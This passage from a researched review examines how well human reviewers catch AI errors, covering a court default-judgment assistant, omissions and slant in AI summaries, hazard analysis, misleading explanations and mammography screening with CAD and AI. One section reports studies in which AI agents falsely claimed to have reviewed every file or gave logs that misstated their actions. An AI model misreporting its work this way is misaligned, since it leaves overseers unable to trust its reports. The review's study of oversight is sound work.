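The strongest contrary evidence comes from a task closer to everyday document review. When a defendant in a debt case does not respond, a court can enter a default judgment for the company claiming the money, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant for this check. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", quotes the passages it relied on, and links to the original pages.

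After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. An AI assistant helped with a randomly chosen half of the reviews. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93% and assisted students 94%. Students who accepted every recommendation would have scored the same as the assistant, slightly below the assisted students' average, but that difference may be chance.

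Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unaided students did slightly better on the same cases. The paired measure therefore shows harm, as it did in the puzzle experiments, though the harm was small and gains elsewhere outweighed it. For six of the seven requirements, assisted students rejected at least as large a share of the defective claims as unaided students did, but there were too few defects to rule out a modest decline.

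The quotations may explain why these students resisted wrong advice so much better than people solving puzzles. A student could compare the recommendation with the page, which is quicker than searching a 55-page file. The review of medical education reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people only the evidence and search results, without the AI's verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

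Ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because the puzzles were easy to check too. Anyone who tested the chatbot's answer of 20p for the pen could have seen within seconds that it was wrong, because the notebook would then cost £2.20 and the total would be £2.40. The law students were trained to recognise defects and had to decide on each part of each requirement, with the relevant quotation beside the recommendation. In contrast, nothing prompted the puzzle-solvers to check the chatbot's answer.

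The students were also much better at their task unaided (88% correct, compared with 46% for the puzzles), so they were better equipped to reject a wrong recommendation. Their assistant's errors arose naturally, whereas Shaw and Nave chose errors that people find intuitively appealing. A misread date or a missed page may be much easier to spot than an answer the reviewer was already inclined to give.

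The legal assistant was wrong about 7% of the time and the puzzle chatbot about half the time. The law students therefore had better reason to defer, yet they seem to have been less willing to follow wrong advice, so rational deference does not explain the difference. No experiment has varied these features one at a time. A useful next experiment would plant intuitively appealing errors in the legal assistant's answers, some with quotations that expose them and some without.

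The students also worked under better conditions than the court's staff, who spend about four minutes on a case and do not use the study's checklist. In a sample of 92 default judgment requests that the court had reviewed without the assistant, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and the court had granted all six.

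## When the AI chooses what the reviewer sees

The law students could compare each of the court assistant's quotations with the original page. If they had received only the quotations, they could still have caught a misread date, but not a defect on a page that the assistant had missed.

A reviewer who relies on material the AI has selected can catch an error only if that material contains evidence of it. Let s be the share of the AI's errors for which it does, and m the reviewer's miss rate on those errors. Then

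reviewer's miss rate = 1 − s × (1 − m)

In the drafting example, the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 drafts. Suppose the material the AI selects contains evidence of 60% of them, and the reviewer misses 10% of those. She then misses 12 of these 120 errors and all of the other 80, so 92 errors escape instead of 20. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the 80. Having her judge the case before she sees the AI's conclusion would not help her catch them, because she would be judging from the same material.

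### A summary without the decisive fact

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers compared AI and physician summaries without knowing who had written them. For a patient who had fallen, one reviewer preferred the AI's summary and objected that the physician's left out a history of arrhythmia (irregular heartbeat), which could have made the patient dizzy. Physicians therefore make this kind of omission too.

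Suppose an AI makes the same omission. A 78-year-old woman with a 60-page medical record comes to hospital after a fall. According to the AI's summary, she fell in her kitchen, has a bruised hip and no fracture, and takes medicine for high blood pressure. The AI recommends painkillers and discharge. The summary leaves out a letter on page 41 from a heart clinic about an episode of arrhythmia last year. A doctor who had read the letter would ask whether she felt faint before falling and check her heart rhythm before sending her home.

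| What the doctor does | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| Checks each statement in the summary against the record | Every statement is true |
| Checks whether the recommendation follows from the summary | It does |
| Compares the summary with a list of what a fall assessment should cover | The cause of the fall is missing |
| Searches the record for heart problems, or asks the patient about them | The arrhythmia |

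The list can show the doctor that something is missing, but not what it is. If the AI had added that the patient "probably tripped", the list would not even have looked incomplete. A hospital could require the AI to fill in a field for heart problems. To leave out the arrhythmia, the AI would then have to write "none", which is a false statement the doctor could check. But this requires someone to know in advance which fields matter.

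Serious omissions seem to be uncommon but not rare. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, 6.8% of the AI's summaries scored two or less out of five for completeness. Of those 20 summaries, ten left out the clinical course and nine left out the management plan. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found clinically relevant omissions, but rated the average potential for harm from individual errors as low. A low average could still include a few very harmful omissions among many trivial ones.

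Showing that omissions lead to worse decisions is harder. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that an AI that had stored a user's preference for short answers left out information critical to the user's decision. The researchers then had another model play the user and make a plan from each reply, but they did not test human readers. One form of the stored preference raised the share of harmful plans from 20% to 23%, and the other forms made no significant difference. The simulated user could fill many gaps from general knowledge, but a reviewer can't work out the contents of an omitted page that way.

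Doctors also have sources of information besides the AI. The physicians in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* still saw the patients themselves, which may help explain why the chatbot's material did not detectably change their decisions.

Sometimes the AI is unaware of the omission too. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent searching an archive that held 4,772 matching documents. Its search tool returned at most 20, under the line "Found 20 document(s)", so the agent could not tell that there were more. Someone who checked its answer against those 20 documents would have judged it accurate. When the researchers added the missing information to this and similar tool outputs, unsupported claims fell by 62 to 92 percentage points. The new outputs also included instructions on how to behave, so the added information may not account for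 the whole improvement. Still, a line such as "20 of 4,772 documents" would show a reviewer without access to the archive that most of the matches had been left out.

### Emphasis and tone

A summary can include every important fact and still mislead by stressing some of them or dropping qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that AI summaries were about twice as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. For example, "the drug helped patients in the trial" might become "the drug helps patients". In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) tested 27 models on news summarisation and found that their summaries often framed events through selective emphasis more than human-written ones did.

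*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared the tone of product reviews and news interviews with that of their AI summaries. The tone differed in 21.86% of cases, but most of the changes were mild, such as from positive to neutral. Only about 1–2% of the product summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The four models tested are now old.

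UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how the same team then tested the effect of such changes on readers. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The researchers had chosen extreme changes in tone, so the 32-point gap reflects the effect of rare reversals rather than typical summaries.

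A larger experiment found smaller effects from less extreme material. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes in the direction they stressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only summaries that stressed harms significantly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

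Reading the source material can partly offset a slanted summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products twice, once after reading an AI summary and again after reading four customer reviews, or in the opposite order. The researchers had edited the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. They estimated that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people read it first, and by about 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews had more influence.

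A reviewer may notice loaded wording or a suspiciously sweeping claim in a summary, but needs the source to judge whether the emphasis is fair. Asking reviewers whether a summary swayed them is unreliable, because participants in this experiment often underestimated how much the summary influenced them. The customer reviews they were given were also short, and a reviewer has much more reason to skip the original when it is a 60-page record.

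### The AI's categories and the competence shadow

An AI that drafts a list of risks also determines which kinds of risk the list covers. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, gives the example of a robot that cares for older people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but leave out how someone with dementia might react to the robot. An engineer could correct the listed hazards and add another type of collision without thinking of dementia. To notice a missing category, the engineer would probably need an outside source, such as incident reports, a carer's experience or a list written without the AI.

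Siddique calls this narrowing of human reasoning the "competence shadow" and attributes it to four mechanisms. The AI's categories limit which hazards engineers think of. Because verifying the AI's items has a clear end, engineers spend most of their time on that and little time exploring what else could go wrong. An engineer who finds a hazard that the AI did not list may doubt the finding and drop it. Finally, managers who see the AI produce a draft in minutes may shorten the schedule.

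To illustrate the combined effect, Siddique supposes that the AI's categories leave 80% of possible hazards within reach, that engineers keep 30% of their effort for exploration, and that they retain 70% of the findings the AI missed. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, so the engineers keep about 17% of their independent ability to find hazards. Cutting the available time by 40% reduces this to about 10%.

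Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations and did not measure them. Multiplying them assumes that the mechanisms are independent, but Siddique argues that time pressure makes the other three worse. The figure of 0.3 also assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards. If the first few hours of searching are the most productive, 30% of the effort might find 60% of the hazards, and the product would double to 0.336.

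The model then compares ways of working. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. An engineer who reviews the AI's draft adds only a few of the hazards it missed:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The alternative is for several engineers and the AI to work separately and for a lead analyst to merge their lists. For k engineers,

share found = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

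Here q_h is the share of hazards that each engineer finds, and q_AI is the share that the AI finds. The term ρ × q_shared represents shared blind spots, the hazards that everyone misses. Siddique sets ρ to 0.3 and q_shared to 0.4. With three engineers, the merged list contains 1 − 0.12 − 0.0008, or about 88%, of hazards. Without the shared term, it would contain 99.9%. Almost all of the misses come from shared blind spots, so adding more engineers would barely help.

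| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| One engineer reviews the AI's draft | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then merge their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer does the analysis, then AI suggests additions | 90% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets three engineers working separately from the AI against one reviewing its draft. With three engineers reviewing the draft, Siddique's formula gives 73%. With only one engineer working separately, the merged list would contain 84% of hazards, less than the 85% that the engineer finds alone. That is impossible if the merged list includes everything the engineer found, so the assumed values are inconsistent. The formula for reviewing a draft also has no term for shared blind spots.

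The model shows how reviewing an AI's draft could be worse than not using the AI at all. Under the assumed values, the AI would have to find about 84% of hazards before an engineer reviewing its draft did as well as one working alone. Siddique gives 74%, but that does not follow from the formula. Whether real reviews are this bad depends on quantities that nobody has measured in safety engineering.

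### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation should give a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more believable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an AI's answer. Some of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether people also saw an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

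| Shown with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, which is why participants agreed with wrong answers so often. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that protection against wrong answers.

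Some explanations did expose the error. The AI answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader could find that mistake without looking anything up. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

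The sources helped because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Links to sources and quotations like the court assistant's don't protect a reviewer if the AI cites accurate sources that support its answer and leaves out those that contradict it.

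An AI can do more damage by arguing for a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two models that did this lowered participants' accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control condition. Unlike most assistants, these models were trying to mislead, but Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can also make arguments for wrong answers more persuasive.

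### An agent's report on its own work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs or visiting websites, and then reports what it did. A reviewer who reads only the report relies on the agent's account of work nobody watched.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports of their work with complete records of their actions. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, although the files would have fitted within its working memory. This test was lenient, since reading one distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it had skipped files.

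Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, and only 366 runs were complete, so more than half of all claims of a complete review must have been false. The agents that made false claims also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file. A well-written report may not reveal which files the agent skipped, but an automatic log of opened files would show this immediately.

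An agent's statement that it has tested its work is also weak evidence that the work is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents tried to check their own work in 99.5% of cases, so knowing that an agent ran a check does little to help a reviewer tell correct work from incorrect work. When a check reported an error, it was usually right, but the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found.

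The full record of a run often contains evidence that the AI's report leaves out. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who read the whole record might spot this evidence, but these records are long and tedious to read.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people doing this kind of checking, each with 12 participants. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident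 that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

In one of the earlier sessions, a participant used the agent to order food from a pizza restaurant. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it. The basket on the restaurant's website contained only two.

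## Mammography: computer-aided detection and double reading

A radiologist who uses computer-aided detection (CAD) can see the whole X-ray, including anything the software missed, unlike someone who reads only an agent's report on its work. Radiologists still miss many of the cancers that the software misses, and they often miss slightly more of them when they can see its marks. Researchers have studied this in breast screening for more than twenty years, using patients whose true diagnosis is known, so mammography offers unusually good data on how often humans and software miss the same things.

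### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram. A reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. If the reader misses a cancer, doctors may find it before the next screening round, in which case they call it an interval cancer. An unnecessary recall takes time, causes worry, and sometimes leads to a biopsy.

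In much of Europe, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step known as arbitration. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that double reading raises sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers detect, by 5–15% compared with single reading. In the United States, more than 70% of screening examinations used computer-aided detection (CAD).

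Two human readers miss many of the same cancers. In a British trial, 50 readers judged the same 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer. Without software, a reader missed 24.7% of the cancers on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, report that all 50 readers found 18 of the cancers, while at least half missed each of 15 others. Eckhardt and Lee's formula, applied to the spread of difficulty in the 2013 paper, implies that two randomly chosen readers would both miss roughly 14% of the cancers. If they failed independently, both would miss about 6%, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 2.4. A second reader would still be well worth having, because the share of cancers missed would fall from 25% to 14% if every cancer that either reader spotted led to a recall.

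Some screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2022) studied the effect of this practice using the records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres. When the first reader had chosen recall, second readers who could see that decision were more likely to choose recall than those who could not. If both readers choose recall, the case skips arbitration, which might have cleared the patient.

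Where the second reader was blinded, the odds of recall were about 8% lower and a slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% compared with 20.6%). The cancer detection rate did not clearly differ. The centres had chosen their own procedures, so other differences between them could explain these results. The study is reasonable evidence that seeing a colleague's decision influences the second reader, but it does not show that blinding increases cancer detection.

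### What CAD was designed to do and how readers used it

CAD was supposed to provide some of the benefit of a second reader without the cost. Readers were meant to judge the mammogram themselves before looking at the software's marks, called prompts, and to use the prompts only to find features they had overlooked. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of these tools, quotes the label of a leading product, R2 ImageChecker, which warned users not to dismiss a suspicious finding just because the software had not marked it.

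The British trial tested this product. Each of the 50 readers judged all 180 mammograms once with prompts and once without, in random order. The trial found no significant effect on sensitivity or on unnecessary recalls. Researchers at City University in London then reanalysed the data, looking beyond the averages. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports their main results.

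The software failed to mark the cancer in 15 of the 60 cancer cases. Readers working without prompts missed 57.1% of those cancers and only 14.0% of the ones the software marked correctly. These figures give a coincident-failure ratio of 2.3. Most of the dependence therefore arose before the software could influence the readers, because the same cancers were hard for both.

About 14% of cancers were missed by both the reader and the software, which is close to the estimate for two human readers. In principle, the software was therefore about as useful a partner as a second radiologist. Readers missed 24.7% of cancers unaided and 24.2% with CAD. They would have missed 14.3% if they had acted on every correct prompt and otherwise kept their unaided decisions.

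One reason is that the software produced far too many false prompts. It placed at least one on 99 of the 120 normal mammograms, so readers had to dismiss most prompts and sometimes dismissed correct ones. The procedure also matters, because when a second radiologist wants to recall a patient and the first does not, the disagreement goes to arbitration, but a reader can dismiss a prompt without telling anyone.

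The software still seems to have influenced readers. On cancers it had marked correctly, 147 decisions were right only with CAD and 113 only without it. On cancers it had missed, 73 were right only with CAD and 89 only without it. Many of these changes would have happened anyway, because readers often change their minds when they see a mammogram again. But the balance differed significantly between the two groups of cancers, which suggests that correct prompts helped and incorrect output did harm.

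Readers also took the absence of prompts as a sign that a mammogram was normal. On normal mammograms with no prompts, they recalled 9.7% of patients when using CAD, compared with 15.5% without it. This benefit was unplanned, but the inference was sensible because a mammogram with no prompts was unusual and probably normal. The same inference is dangerous when the software has missed a cancer.

The software was designed to help readers notice features they might overlook. Observers who sat with readers saw them use its prompts this way, but also to decide what doubtful features meant. One reader said of a patient with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

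Readers can also recall a patient who has cancer because of a feature that is not the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, examined the forms on which readers had marked the features they found suspicious. In the 45 less obvious cancer cases available for study, about 13.5% of recalls were of this kind, and they were equally common with and without CAD. A correct prompt made readers 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a cancerous feature suspicious, and a missing or wrong prompt made them 3.7 points less likely to do so.

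### Help for some readers and harm for others

The small average change could also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases without CAD, and ranked the cancers by how many readers missed them. CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating readers on the 15 harder ones. These six had found about 40% of the harder cancers unaided, and the software correctly marked only four of the 15.

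This finding is tentative, because Povyakalo and colleagues set the dividing lines after seeing the results, and six readers is a very small sample. The original investigators had looked for a difference between more and less able readers and found none. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because readers selected for an unusually good session tend to do worse in another one regardless of the software. Povyakalo and colleagues argued that this was unlikely to explain the result, because a reader's ranking was only weakly related to their sensitivity.

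The 2008 analysis reduced the problem by ranking readers on both sessions together. It again estimated that the most effective 10–20% of readers did worse with CAD on some features of moderate difficulty. The software had marked these features correctly, so deference to wrong output can't explain the result. One suggestion was that good readers found the prompts distracting, or had learned to treat a prompt on a borderline feature as probably false.

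American practice may show the same pattern. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD boost spotting cancers shows variation* describes a University of Pittsburgh study of 56,000 mammograms in which cancer detection rose by only 1.7% with CAD. According to a separate analysis of that study, detection fell among radiologists who read at least 8,000 mammograms a year, although reading volume is an imperfect measure of skill.

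### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The British trial contained too few software misses to measure their effect precisely, so the City University team assembled a harder set of 60 cases. The set included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*). Twenty readers from the original trial judged the cases with CAD and found only 52% of the cancers. To test whether the cases were too hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers without CAD, who found 68%.

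Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. The gap was widest for cancers on mammograms with no prompts, where readers found 33% of them with CAD and 54% without it.

The two groups were not randomly assigned, and they seem to have differed in more than their use of CAD. Readers with CAD also found fewer of the cancers that the software marked correctly (81% compared with 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant), and they recalled fewer healthy patients. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If so, the software's errors did not cause all of the gap on the cancers it missed.

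Some of these readers seem not to have noticed how badly the software performed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, five thought the prompts had been more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, though the proportion had risen from a quarter to two thirds.

To avoid comparing different readers, an American experiment had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, once with CAD and once without, six months apart (Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, 2006, *Testing the Effect of Computer-Assisted Detection on Interpretive Performance in Screening Mammography*). Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reports the results. Without CAD, the radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers diagnosed within a year, and with it they found 62%. But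 for visible masses that the software had not marked, sensitivity was 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it.

The table shows all these results as miss rates. The follow-up row excludes the six probably invisible cancers, and its miss rates for the software are averages weighted by the number of cancers.

| Study | Marked cancers missed, without CAD | Marked cancers missed, with CAD | Unmarked cancers missed, without CAD | Unmarked cancers missed, with CAD |
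|---|---|---|---|---|
| British trial, 50 readers | 14.0% | 12.4% | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| City University follow-up, 39 readers | 10% | 19% | 38% | 53% |
| Taplin and colleagues, 19 readers | 17.3% | 16.9% | 62.6% | 69.9% |

("Unmarked" here means that the software did not mark the cancer, even if it marked something else.)

Taplin and colleagues provide the best estimate of the software's influence on readers, because the same people read the same mammograms with and without CAD. CAD raised the miss rate on unmarked masses by about 7 percentage points. This increase is small compared with the 45-point difference in miss rate between marked and unmarked masses when readers could not see the marks. Hiding the marks would have prevented the 7-point increase but would not have reduced the 45-point difference.

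### CAD in routine screening

Some early studies of CAD in real clinics were encouraging. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), radiologists found 105 cancers in 21,349 mammograms, and the software's marks led them to eight more. Recalls rose too, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable.

This kind of study can't measure how often the radiologist and the software both miss a cancer. The total of 113 included only cancers that the radiologists found with or without the software's help. It left out any that both missed, so the radiologists' reported sensitivity of 92.9% was probably too high. To find those cancers, researchers have to follow the women for a year or more and record who is diagnosed later.

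In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including earlier mammograms from 31 women with interval cancers that had been read as negative. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of them. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of these readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. With CAD, they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%, so at least part of the gain may have come from recalling more people.

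The large American evaluations were mostly disappointing. One covered more than 200,000 patients at 43 centres over four years. According to Alberdi and colleagues, cancer detection hardly improved, while recalls and biopsies increased significantly. A later study covered 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that sensitivity in this study was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, with almost no difference in unnecessary recalls.

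These comparisons were observational. Centres that bought CAD may have differed from those that did not, and radiologists may have used it in place of careful reading rather than after it. The evaluations are therefore better evidence about CAD as clinics actually used it, which is usually what matters for a safety argument, than about CAD used as its label directs.

*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), a British study, compared double reading with a single reader using CAD on the same mammograms from about 28,000 women. Of the 227 cancers that at least one procedure found, double reading found 199 and the single reader with CAD found 198, so only 170 were found by both. Double reading missed 28 that the other procedure found, and the single reader with CAD missed 29.

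AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that single readers in this trial passed over 16 cancers that the software had marked correctly. Neither breast density nor the size or number of the marks explained why.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Current AI systems for mammography learn from large numbers of images and usually score the whole examination as well as marking suspicious areas. They produce far fewer false marks than the older software, so readers have better reason to trust them and could be more easily persuaded by a wrong score.

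In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
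|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced readers gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The 60-point drop for inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice. The harm from wrong advice alone is unknown because nobody rated the mammograms without advice. If these readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones removed 40. If they would have rated 50% correctly, each effect was about 30 points. The trial of physicians using ChatGPT has the same limitation, because it compared wrong advice only with right advice.

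The design differed from screening in other ways. Wrong suggestions were much more common than a good product would produce, and the researchers planted them, whereas naturally occurring errors would tend to fall on images that people also find difficult. The study had only five very experienced readers. A wrong BI-RADS rating doesn't always change the patient's care, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. The experiment is good evidence that a visible rating can pull radiologists towards it, but a poor basis for estimating how many cancers they would miss.

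### AI as a separate reader

Screening programmes can reduce this pull by hiding the AI's result from the human reader. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report a study of 55,581 women in which an AI system and two radiologists each judged every mammogram. A panel then discussed any woman whom at least one of the three had flagged. The researchers counted how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

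| Who judged the mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged, and the radiologists found 23 that the AI had missed. The AI alone found fewer cancers than two radiologists, but one radiologist paired with the AI did better than two radiologists together. These figures illustrate the earlier argument by Strigini and colleagues that a checker with different weaknesses can add more than one that is better on average.

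As in the CAD studies, the table leaves out cancers that all three missed. Hiding the AI's result keeps it from influencing the first judgement, but some cancers are still hard for both the readers and the AI to detect. Anchoring can also occur at the panel, whose members may discount a warning if they know that only the AI flagged the woman, or accept a false one after seeing too many correct ones.

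### AI as a safety net and as triage

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women screened in Germany by 119 radiologists. The radiologists could choose to use AI software that labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal. The software also had a safety net, an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious.

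Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate did not rise. The safety net led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Conversely, human readers sent some women for further discussion even though the AI had labelled them normal, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses.

The tenfold difference between how often the AI corrected people and how often people corrected the AI is not a fair comparison, because the two functions put people in different positions. The safety net alerted readers only after they had made a judgement, whereas the normal label was visible beforehand and may have discouraged them from looking hard. Readers may also have missed some cancers that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison between the groups depends on statistical adjustment. The study did not report interval cancers,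 which would reveal more of the cancers that both missed.

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups and followed them for interval cancers. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas. MASAI therefore combined triage, in which the AI's score determines how many radiologists read a case, with an aid that is visible during reading.

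Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

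| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%, with a similar rate of unnecessary recalls. The trial showed, as intended, that interval cancers did not become substantially more common, but it did not establish that they became rarer. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

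The improvement in sensitivity looks more impressive than the reduction in interval cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the additional cancers would evidently not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ (had not yet spread into surrounding tissue). All 76 raise sensitivity, whether or not they would have done harm, so interval cancers are the better measure of harmful cancers that screening misses.

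### How correlated errors can coexist with better results

MASAI is consistent with the evidence that people and software fail together, because a reader can miss more of the AI's errors and still miss fewer cancers overall.

Suppose the AI flags 800 of 1,000 cancers and misses the other 200. An unaided reader misses 14% of the 800 and 60% of the 200, or 112 + 120 = 232 in all. A reader who sees the AI's output misses 5% of the 800 and 67% of the 200, or 40 + 134 = 174. The reader's total misses fall by a quarter, but the number of cancers that both the reader and the AI miss rises from 120 to 134, and the coincident-failure ratio rises from 2.6 to 3.9.

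The fall from 232 to 174 is the result that matters to a patient about to be screened. An organisation estimating how well the reader protects against the AI's errors needs a different figure, 134 out of 200, because a successful trial of the whole arrangement doesn't show that the reader is a strong independent check.

Older CAD failed to produce such a result largely because its correct prompts helped so little. In the experiment by Taplin and colleagues, these prompts reduced misses on marked masses by less than half a percentage point, too little to offset the harm on unmarked ones. A more accurate system with fewer false marks can improve that balance even if its omissions influence readers just as easily.

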